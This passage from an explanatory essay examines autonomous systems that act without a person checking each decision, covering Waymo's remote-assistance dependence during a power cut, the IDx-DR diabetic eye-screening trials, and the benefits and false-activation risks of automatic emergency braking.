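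| A school bus is loading | Not published | Until the bus moves off | The car stays stopped, as it should |
| A passenger leaves a door open | Not published | Minutes | The car can't take its next passenger |

Waymo is a counterexample to the claim that high-stakes AI needs a person to catch its errors. Remote workers can't prevent most collisions, because they aren't watching and would have no time to act, yet the cars crash less often than human drivers do. But Brooks is right that Waymo depends on people to keep its cars moving.

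The power cut gives some evidence for this division. Late help led to blocked streets, and Waymo told KQED that its cars crossed the dark intersections without incident. But this was only one evening, and Waymo stopped offering rides about an hour after the surge began.

Brooks proposes the intervention rate as the key measure, because it will determine whether the companies make money. Safety also depends on when the requests for help come. A fleet that needs help once per 1,000 miles, at random, is much easier to support than one with the same average whose requests all come on the evening of a power cut. Companies should therefore publish the average rate, the rate in the busiest hour and the longest waits for help. Senator Markey made a start by asking seven companies how often people intervene.

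### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Some medical software also works without a person checking each result, but in a much narrower context. Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the blood vessels of the retina, usually with no symptoms until the damage is advanced. Patients need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which makes the diagnosis itself.

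A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs each eye with a specified camera. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough. If they are, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If they aren't, the staff retake them or refer the patient anyway.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff took the pictures after brief training. The trial compared the software's results with an expert reading centre's grading of wider photographs and a retinal scan of the same patients, which is a stricter standard than an ordinary doctor's examination. The centre did not use the software's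 results in its grading.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected about 87% of those cases. The target was 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 82% to 91%, so the true detection rate could be slightly below the target. The software correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. It gave a result for 96% of patients.

The automated test misses one case in eight, and nobody checks its results, but it can still find more cases than specialists do when many patients never see one. Suppose 100 patients in a group have the disease. If only half of them ever see a specialist, 50 cases go undetected even if the specialist never makes a mistake. If all 100 take the automated test, about 13 go undetected. The disease also usually develops slowly, and patients should return in a year, so a later test may catch a missed case.

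A randomised trial supports the idea that convenience matters. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered 164 young people with diabetes either an automated eye test at their clinic appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. The trial did not measure how many people kept their sight.

The narrow conditions a system is designed for have to hold where it is used. When Google tested a similar system in clinics in Thailand, 21% of the images were not good enough for it to grade, partly because of poor lighting, as Beede and colleagues reported in 2020. Rejecting those images was correct, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist for no medical reason.

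Use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for automated diabetic eye tests between 2018 and mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. That count is now old, and it leaves out tests that clinics didn't bill separately. Even so, good trial results and official approval were not enough to bring the system into wide use quickly.

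### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reverses the usual form of oversight by having the machine catch the driver's errors. The driver controls the car as normal, but if sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver doesn't react, the car brakes without waiting for approval, which nobody could give in time.

Cicchino (2017), of IIHS, compared crash records and found that cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle in front half as often as cars without them, and such crashes with injuries fell by 56%. In the terms used for human reviewers, this is a catch rate of about 50%. That is a large gain when the system supplements a driver, though it would be a weak result if the system were the car's only safeguard.

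The benefit of automatic emergency braking depends on the conditions. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that versions designed to detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no reduction on unlit roads in the dark. That result gives drivers no basis for relying on the system on such roads at night.

In automatic emergency braking, a false activation is more dangerous than a missed one. If the system misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in an older car without it, but if it brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. If the software assesses the road ten times a second for 300 hours of driving a year, it makes 10.8 million assessments. Even one mistake in a million would then cause about 11 false stops a year. Reducing this to one false stop every ten years would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

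Designers therefore make the system wait until it has detected a hazard several times and a crash is nearly certain. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less room to stop. Uber handled the same tradeoff badly when it delayed hard braking in its test cars.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) still sometimes stops cars when nothing is in the way. In 2019 NHTSA investigated about 550,000 Nissan Rogues after more than 800 complaints of false braking and reports of 14 crashes. Nissan said that certain railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights could trigger the brakes. Complaints covered well under 1% of the cars, but many drivers probably never complained. NHTSA's 2024 AEB rule includes false-activation tests, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard.

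### Are a narrow context and strong testing enough?

Automated eye screening and automatic emergency braking mostly meet the conditions for reliable use. Each system does one task, and researchers have measured how well it does that task in ordinary use or close to it. Both also have a good fallback, since a specialist examines the patient when the screening software can't grade an image, and the driver is still driving when the braking system does nothing.

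Waymo's software has a much wider task, and its fallback is worse because no driver can take over. Stopping is usually safe for the passenger, but it can harm people outside the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. To find this problem, Waymo would have had to test the whole operation, including the remote workers and the phone lines, with hundreds of cars requesting help at once. More testing of individual cars at dark traffic signals would not have revealed it, since nearly all could cross one.

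Software updates also make safety harder to establish. The eye-screening trial tested a fixed version of the software, whereas Waymo changes its driving software regularly, and an update introduced the school-bus fault. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a new version has fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers would take about 14 million miles without such a crash, or about three and a half weeks at four million miles a week. Showing the same for deaths would take close to 300 million miles, or well over a year, and by then Waymo would have replaced the software several times.

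A company in this position has to look for dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and people still have to do much of that work. Waymo found its school-bus fault by monitoring its cars and analysing why more of them were passing buses. It finished the software fix eight weeks after the first known case and kept carrying passengers throughout.
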